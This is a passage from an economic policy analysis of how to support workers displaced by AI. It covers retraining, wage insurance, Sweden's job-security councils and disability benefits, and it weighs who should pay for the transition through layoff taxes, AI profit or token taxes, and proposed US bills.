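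### Retraining for AI-exposed workers and Sweden's job-security councils

Levy Yeyati cites a 2025 study by Benjamin Hyman and co-authors which suggests that formal retraining can also help workers from AI-exposed jobs move into new work, though those who trained for other AI-exposed occupations gained less. Public programmes pay for much of this training, but trainees lose the pay from any work they give up to attend.

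In Sweden, employers and unions set up job-security councils through collective agreements. The councils give laid-off workers advice, help with job applications and sometimes training. Because many employers contribute, firms that lay nobody off help pay for services to workers laid off by other firms. Workers may also bear part of the cost if their unions accept slightly smaller raises in return.

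One practical advantage of the councils over TAA is that nobody has to prove what caused a layoff. The councils may also be one reason Swedish workers lose relatively little. The comparison of seven countries can't confirm this, because Sweden also has extensive public programmes, and Danish workers lose about as little without the same councils.

### Disability benefits and early retirement

Some displaced workers never return to work and live on disability benefits or a pension instead. Hyman cites research finding that Americans hurt by Chinese competition turned to disability insurance more than to Trade Adjustment Assistance. Leaving work for benefits can be a reasonable choice for someone in poor health with few job prospects, but it is expensive.

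Suppose a 55-year-old loses her job and, instead of taking another that pays $45,000 a year, claims $20,000 a year in disability benefits until she is 65. Over those ten years, taxpayers pay her $200,000, and she receives $250,000 less than she would have earned. Their combined loss is $450,000, the value of the work she doesn't do. Her extra free time offsets some of that loss, and if her health is bad enough, she might not have kept the new job anyway.

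Early retirement works in much the same way, although a company pension puts some of the cost on an employer or a pension fund. Both routes keep people out of the unemployment figures, so a town can have low unemployment after a factory closes because many of the factory's former workers have stopped looking for work.

Small changes to benefit rules can keep more people in the labour force. Levy Yeyati cites studies finding that longer unemployment benefits in the United States made people less likely to stop looking for work and had little effect on how quickly they found it. When Norway let people keep some of their disability benefit after taking a job, the extra tax they paid more than covered the cost, according to research that Hyman and colleagues cite.

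### Tariffs and aid to places

Tariffs are meant to save local factory jobs by making competing imports more expensive. Customers, including those who have lost jobs, pay for much of this protection through higher prices. Autor and colleagues reviewed recent research and found little support for tariffs as a remedy, because tariffs did not appear to reduce joblessness in the places that had lost work. One likely reason is that a tariff can't easily bring back a factory that has closed, sold its machines and lost its suppliers.

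Governments can instead direct aid to the places themselves, for example by subsidising companies that invest there. In theory, the economic case for this is better than the case for tariffs. A new employer may attract others, and people who can't afford to move may benefit from jobs nearby. But Autor and colleagues found that few studies had tested whether such aid reduces the damage from foreign competition.

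Even a subsidy that creates jobs might not help the people who lost theirs. After the China trade shock, most new jobs in the exposed towns went to young people and recent immigrants. A company that gets a grant to open an office in a former factory town might hire the same kinds of people. Taxpayers elsewhere would pay for the grant, and local property owners would gain if house prices rose.

Aid that helps workers move can hurt the places they leave. Hyman found that in counties with high unemployment, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) made workers about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 50 points more likely to change industry. Those who moved presumably did so for better work. But they left local shops with fewer customers and schools with fewer pupils, so their towns may have needed more help.

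Wage insurance avoided this conflict because it did not cause people to move. It also worked about equally well in areas with high and low unemployment. A government could therefore offer it in a town that has lost a large employer and expect most of the extra earnings to stay there.

### Which results might apply to AI

The effect of a weak job market is probably the finding most likely to apply to service workers, because it doesn't depend on what caused the layoff. But the national unemployment rate could be a poor guide to the job market they face. If AI cut jobs in insurance, accounting and customer support at the same time, a claims clerk might face something like a recession even while builders and nurses were in short supply.

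Wage insurance has been tested on a fairly broad group. TAA covered some service workers, including those at suppliers of firms hurt by trade, and the effects did not differ noticeably by education or sex. But wage insurance pays people for taking a lower-paid job, such as one at $40,000 after losing one at $50,000, so it would help displaced workers only if they could find other jobs, even badly paid ones.

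The results for retraining are harder to apply. Hyman's sample mostly represents free-standing rural factories, and he studied workers who had earned less than $50,000 a year. In 2001–07, computer operator and office clerk were among the jobs that TAA trainees most often prepared for. Office clerks are now among the workers most exposed to AI and least able to cope with losing a job. Other trainees trained as medical assistants or nursing aides, whose physical work should be harder to automate, but those jobs could not absorb everyone without affecting pay.

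Cheng and Schaal write that it is still unclear which industries workers should retrain for. The fading gains from TAA make this a serious problem. If short courses lost their value within ten years when most office work was still growing, a course for an exposed job could lose its value much sooner. Longer training might hold its value better, but it costs more and leaves a 58-year-old few years to use it. Course places may also be scarce if many industries shrink at once.

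Some programs that help workers in recessions are poorly suited to automation by AI. Cheng and Schaal point to Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, which helped keep unemployment down during the 2008 financial crisis. It replaces part of workers' lost pay when an employer cuts their hours instead of dismissing them. That makes sense when orders are likely to recover. If AI has taken over the work for good, the scheme can only postpone the layoffs, though workers could use the time to look for another job.

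A programme limited to workers who lost their jobs to AI would also need someone to decide who qualifies. TAA's investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed considerable judgement to separate job losses caused by trade from those caused by automation. AI would be harder to identify as the cause, particularly when a firm lays people off because its customers have switched to another company's AI.

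None of this evidence covers people who never got the job. TAA and wage insurance both required a previous employer, and wage insurance payments were based on the earlier wage. A graduate whom an insurance company would have hired before it bought AI has neither, so a programme for her would have to use another eligibility test, such as how long she has been looking for work.

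## Who should pay for the transition

Federal taxpayers funded retraining and wage insurance for American workers who lost their jobs to imports. Importers and their customers gained from the trade but paid nothing extra. Governments could fund an AI transition the same way, or they could charge the employers that automate or the companies that sell the AI. The choice depends partly on whether those who gain from automation owe anything to the workers it displaces.

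### The compensation argument

A common defence of disruptive change has three steps:

1. The winners gain more than the losers lose.
2. The winners could therefore compensate the losers in full and still be better off.
3. The change is therefore justified.

A change that satisfies the first two steps passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The hypothetical $20 tax-preparation service passes easily. Its million customers save $80 each. If each of them paid $30 a year into a fund, the fund could replace the $30 million that the old workers and owners lose every year, and each customer would still be $50 ahead.

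But the third step doesn't follow from the second. If nobody sets up the fund, each preparer is still $15,000 a year poorer, even though her old customers could have compensated her. Justifying the change without compensation requires another premise, for example that only total income matters. That premise would also justify a change that took $15,000 from a clerk and gave $16,000 to a billionaire.

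Compensating people who lose from automation can also fail, because it is hard to redistribute money without distorting the economy. Costinot and Werning (2022) explain in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that a government able to give each person a fixed payment, regardless of earnings, could share the gains without distorting production. In practice, governments can mostly observe people's incomes, but not which skills have lost value, so they have to use taxes that discourage some useful work. If a government couldn't compensate anyone, a change that hurt even one person would require a judgement about whose interests matter more.

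The best reply to the objection about unpaid compensation is that someone who loses from one change may gain from dozens of others, so accepting every change that passes the test could leave nearly everyone better off. But a tax preparer who loses $15,000 a year would need about 188 other changes that each saved her $80 a year to offset that loss. The reply also works only if the losses fall on different people each time. If AI takes over tax preparation, then bookkeeping, then payroll, the same person could lose three times. A 58-year-old also has little time left to benefit from other changes.

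Even where the reply works, it supports some compensation, because people who don't know which change will hurt them would probably give up a little of each gain to insure against a large loss.

### Leaving the loss with displaced workers

If governments do nothing new, displaced workers bear most of the loss, though some of it falls on taxpayers and local shops. Employers automate faster than they would if they had to cover the loss. Workers can't avoid it, but some can shift part of it to taxpayers by claiming disability benefits.

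Leaving the costs with displaced workers is easy to administer and gives people a strong reason to leave a declining trade. It is also fairer when the worker knew the risk and earned extra pay for taking it, which might describe someone who starts training as a tax preparer in 2026 but not someone who started in 1996. Private insurance is unlikely to cover these losses, because the workers at greatest risk would be the most eager to buy it and many of them might claim at once.

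### Charging employers that automate

Employers can contribute through severance pay, longer notice or a tax on layoffs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a layoff tax and a displaced-worker surcharge among its options for US policymakers. American employers already face a mild form of layoff tax, because their unemployment insurance tax usually rises, up to a limit, when former staff claim benefits.

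Suppose a law requires employers to pay $15,000 in severance for every job they automate. Owners would bear most of this cost for current staff, whose wages are already agreed. New staff might pay for their own severance through lower wages. If a new clerk has a 10% chance of losing her job to AI each year, the requirement costs her employer an average of about $1,500 a year, and the employer may offer her a salary that much lower. Customers could also bear some of the cost if every competitor faced the same charge and raised its prices.

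A one-off charge of $15,000 wouldn't stop an employer that could save $20,000 a year by automating, but it might delay one that could save only $2,000. It could also make employers more reluctant to hire, which would hurt entrants. Employers could avoid the charge by not replacing people who leave, or by using contractors. An American bank that cancelled a Philippine call-centre contract would owe nothing, because it never employed the staff.

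Severance is least useful when an outside product takes an industry's customers. The AI tax service never employed a preparer, so it would owe no severance. The old firms would owe it just as their revenue disappeared. A severance law would have worked much better for the telephone companies, which gained from automatic exchanges, than for Britannica, which lost its buyers.

Advance notice of layoffs is a cheaper way to help workers. US law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Employers often know their plans much earlier than that. Telephone companies, for example, spent two or three years preparing to automate an exchange.

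*The AI Layoff Trap* gives a different reason to charge employers. In its model, workers who lose their jobs spend less at every firm, and the firm that replaced them bears only part of this loss. The tax that corrects the problem is:

tax per automated task = ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N)

Here ℓ is the total loss of sales from automating the task and N is the number of firms. If there are ten firms and the total loss is $1,000, the automating firm already bears $100, so the tax is $900. The government would have to observe how much each firm automates, though records of AI purchases might help. It would also have to decide who gets the revenue. Returning it to the firms would restore their profits but give the displaced workers nothing.

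### Charging AI developers

A tax on AI companies' profits would raise no money from the $20 tax service, because it sells at cost. If the supplier charged $60 instead, it would make $40 million a year, and a 75% profit tax would raise the $30 million that the old workers and owners lose. The supplier's shareholders would bear the tax. Customers needn't pay more, because the price that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. But over time, investors might put less money into AI, and companies might report their profits in countries with lower taxes.

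Taxes on AI profits may also raise too little early in the transition. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. In Jackson and Kanik's model of a monopoly AI supplier, the supplier's profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it replaces, so even a tax that took all the profit could not make up those losses. They would add a tax on workers who help build AI, whose pay rises fastest. If the aim is only to keep replaced workers as well off as before, that tax rises at first and later falls because the AI builders' incomes grow. If replaced workers are to share equally in the gains, it has to keep rising. Neither tax reduces work in the model, which assumes that everyone works a fixed amount, but real engineers could move abroad.

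Governments could instead tax AI use, which would raise money even from unprofitable companies. US congressman Greg Casar argued in an opinion piece that such a tax would work "even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit", according to his office. Some proposals would tax each token, the small piece of text or other data that an AI model processes. If suppliers compete closely, they would pass most of this tax on to customers, including hospitals and schools that had not laid anyone off.

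A token tax is also hard to design. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that AI providers can redefine what counts as a token, and cites an estimate that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a tax of $1 per million tokens might be 10% of the price this year and 20 times the price next year. A tax on AI revenue avoids this problem. Customers could still switch to untaxed foreign models, so the paper suggests also taxing payments that cross the border.

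*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things. The distinction matters because a tax on business use can discourage efficient production, as a tax on factory machines would. A tax on an AI companion app would mainly raise the app's price, while a tax on AI that reads medical scans could lead a hospital to keep a slower and more expensive method.

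Supporters of AI taxes often argue that the present system favours automation. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $3,825 for a worker who earns $50,000, but none on an AI system that does the same job. The Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, disagrees because firms can always deduct workers' pay from taxable profits but can't always do the same for equipment. Both points are correct, so whether the system favours automation depends on the worker, the equipment and the year's depreciation rules. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that payroll taxes also fund retirement and health programmes, which lose money when employers replace workers.

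A government could also take shares in AI companies. Existing shareholders would pay at once, and a single transfer wouldn't change what the companies charge, though fear of another transfer might discourage investors. Unlike the revenue from a fixed tax, the value of the shares would probably rise if AI companies became very profitable by replacing workers, which is when displaced workers would most need help. But AI might destroy an industry and earn little from it, as Encarta did with printed encyclopedias, and the public's shares would then be worth little.

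### What developers should charge

AI companies could also choose to make less profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what a monopoly AI company should charge if it cares about society as well as its shareholders:

(price − cost) ÷ price = M ÷ ε

Cost is the amount the company spends to supply one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. M is 1 for a company that cares only about profit. Concern for overall welfare lowers M, and a wish to avoid disrupting workers raises it. If a service costs $20 per unit to supply and ε is 3, a company that cares only about profit charges $30, one with an M of 0.5 charges $24, and one with an M of zero charges $20.

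For each of 525 US occupations, Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to an imaginary AI that could do the job at half the cost. A company that cared only about profit would initially charge about 32% above cost. A company that also cared about welfare, including who gained and lost, would charge about 15% above cost. Protecting low-paid workers hardly affected the result because many live in better-off households. The average cashier's household, for instance, is close to the middle of the income distribution.

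A company that also wanted to limit disruption would at first charge about 33% above cost for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15% for AI that replaces highly paid ones. Both markups would settle at 20% as workers moved to other jobs.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that taxing AI would be a mistake if its suppliers have a lot of market power. High prices already slow the replacement of workers, and a tax would make customers pay even more. They add that concern for workers should count for more when suppliers compete, because competition keeps prices low. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company that would have to pay such taxes.

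Low prices don't compensate displaced workers, however. The former tax preparers lose just as much whether the AI service charges $20 or $60.

### How large an automation tax should be

Economists have also calculated the best tax on automation when a government can redistribute income in other ways. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models workers who choose either routine or non-routine work when young and can't switch later. In the model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive.

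The government in the model wants to support routine workers, but it sees only incomes. If it is too generous to people on low incomes, highly paid workers can cut their hours and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the pay gap, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government give routine workers more.

In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax is 5.1% of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade and 0.6% in the third. It then falls to zero, because everyone who chose routine work before the plan began has retired. Younger people can still choose other work, and generous support would give them less reason to do so. If robots get cheaper as fast as computers did, the tax starts at 5.7% and almost disappears after ten years, so a government that waited a decade to introduce it would miss most of the benefit.

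Existing routine workers gain the equivalent of up to 2.2% more consumption, and existing non-routine workers lose about as much. The overall gain is only 0.21%. The plan also depends on a promise not to bring the tax back, which later governments would be tempted to break. Each new generation of routine workers will eventually be too old to switch, and a government could then help them by restoring the tax. If young people expect the tax to return, more of them will choose routine work.

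Costinot and Werning reached a similarly small figure by a different method. They started from estimates of how robots had changed pay at different income levels, and did not have to assume exactly how robots replace workers. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports their published estimate as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The tax on a $100,000 robot would be at most $3,700, too little to deter an employer that expects to save $20,000 a year. The best tax may also fall as robots spread, because each extra robot then adds less to inequality.

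These results are consistent with giving displaced workers substantial help. In both models, income taxes and transfers do most of the redistribution, and the robot tax adds only a slight improvement. The models also leave out long spells of unemployment, which were part of the case for slowing automation.

Findings about taxing earlier automation may not apply to AI, which can do analytical work as well as routine tasks. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) suggests that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office and professional workers start to consider manual jobs. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) argue that any fixed policy is fragile, because nobody knows whether AI will mainly replace workers or help them. That favours taxes and benefits that adjust automatically to conditions such as unemployment.

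### Charging taxpayers at large

General taxation spreads the cost most widely and doesn't require anyone to define AI. It has little direct effect on adoption, though generous support might encourage some layoffs. Who bears the cost depends on which taxes rise. Taxes on labour provide about three-quarters of US federal revenue, according to Ramzanali, so a rise in existing taxes would fall mainly on other workers, including some AI might displace next.

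Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely less on taxing labour if AI reduces the demand for it. Higher taxes on investment income would put more of the cost on shareholders, but they can often postpone capital gains tax by not selling. A consumption tax is harder to avoid and would reach AI profits when their owners spent them, but displaced workers would also pay it on their purchases.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

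Suppose an insurer buys an AI system, loses a large client and dismisses 100 clerks. Managers think 60 of the jobs were lost to AI and 40 to the client's departure, but they can't say which clerks are in which group. A programme that requires each clerk to prove that AI was the cause might reject all of them, while one that accepts everyone would help 40 people who lost their jobs because the client left.

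Employers' stated reasons for layoffs would become less reliable if a tax depended on them. If only layoffs attributed to AI were taxed, a company that now blames AI to impress investors would have a reason to blame a lost client instead. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares several taxes and rates a tax on layoffs caused by automation as harder to audit than a tax on AI use.

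A government could avoid judging individual cases by helping everyone who loses a job in a rapidly shrinking occupation. This would include people whose employers never used AI but lost customers to it. It would still exclude people trying to enter the occupation, because they haven't lost a job.

### Whether AI's victims deserve more

One argument for special treatment is that the change that eliminates a clerk's job also makes other people richer, and some of their gain could be used to compensate her. Public policy may also have contributed to her loss. Ramzanali lists sales-tax exemptions and faster depreciation among the tax breaks that have helped pay for the AI boom. If AI makes her skills less valuable everywhere, she may also lose more than someone whose employer closed.

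A clerk who loses a job to AI has the same bills to pay as one whose employer went bankrupt because of fraud. If workers displaced by AI usually lose more, a programme can pay according to the size of each loss, whatever the cause, as wage insurance does. The argument that workers are owed compensation when public policy contributed to their job loss is harder to answer, but it applies equally to those who lose jobs because of a trade agreement or an environmental rule. A society also cannot compensate every loss that comes from someone else's success. For example, a baker whose customers prefer the new shop next door has no obvious claim on its owner.

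The case for making those who profit from AI pay is stronger than the case for limiting aid to workers who lose their jobs to it. A government could tax AI companies and spend the money on everyone who loses a job, without having to prove what caused any particular layoff.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Several American politicians have proposed something close to this. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) described bills from Senators Mark Kelly and Bernie Sanders. Two more proposals appear in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, and *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), from the Senate Finance Committee. None had become law by autumn 2026.

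| Sponsor | Who would pay | What the money would fund | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million, by handing over half their shares | Dividends to the public, health care, education and housing | Bill since June, no co-sponsors by late September |
| Casar | Large AI companies, on their revenue or the value of their tokens | New jobs in building, child care and elder care | Bill since August, with two House colleagues |
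| Kelly | The largest technology companies, on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Worker programmes and unemployment benefit of at least 75% of pay for 26 weeks | Bill since September, no co-sponsors at the time |
| Wyden | Data-centre operators | Worker assistance, alongside wider unemployment insurance and payments for retraining | Draft text in October, with three Senate co-sponsors for the worker bill |

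Casar's tax rate would rise with unemployment, which partly answers Choi and Connell's objection to fixed policies. His bill also covers open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. For these, the company using the model would pay, but only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, so tax inspectors would again have to decide why jobs were lost. Wyden's retraining payments, called Transition Wages, raise the same problem because they are for workers displaced by AI. His wider unemployment insurance avoids it by covering people whatever the cause of their unemployment.

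AI companies have accepted in principle that they should pay more, but have not committed to an amount. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically. They also quote OpenAI's 2026 suggestion to raise taxes on capital gains, corporate income or sustained returns from AI.

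Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) found Republicans divided over taxing AI. Senator Mike Rounds warned that a tax would slow American AI development and help China, while Senator Josh Hawley called the effort to tax AI companies "not bad". Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation said the worst predictions about jobs had not come true, and favoured reforms that would be sensible with or without AI.

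Governments elsewhere have been cautious too. Dizikes reported in 2022 that South Korea had reduced its incentives for firms to use robots, and that the European Union had considered a robot tax but not enacted one. By May 2026, lawmakers in several countries were proposing AI taxes but struggling to define what they would tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Sweden's job-security councils, which unions and employers run together, offer unions an older model that doesn't require a new tax.

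Cheng and Schaal describe proposals for "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a share of the economy's assets. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want governments to start experimenting with it now because spreading ownership widely could take decades. The policy would therefore do little for people who lose their jobs in the next few years.

Wyden's bill could help sooner, but its longest benefits might start too late for workers if only one industry collapses. Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that these benefits would last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26. The United States has about 2.6 million customer service representatives in a labour force of roughly 170 million. If they all lost their jobs at once and nobody else did, national unemployment would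 rise from 4% to about 5.5%.
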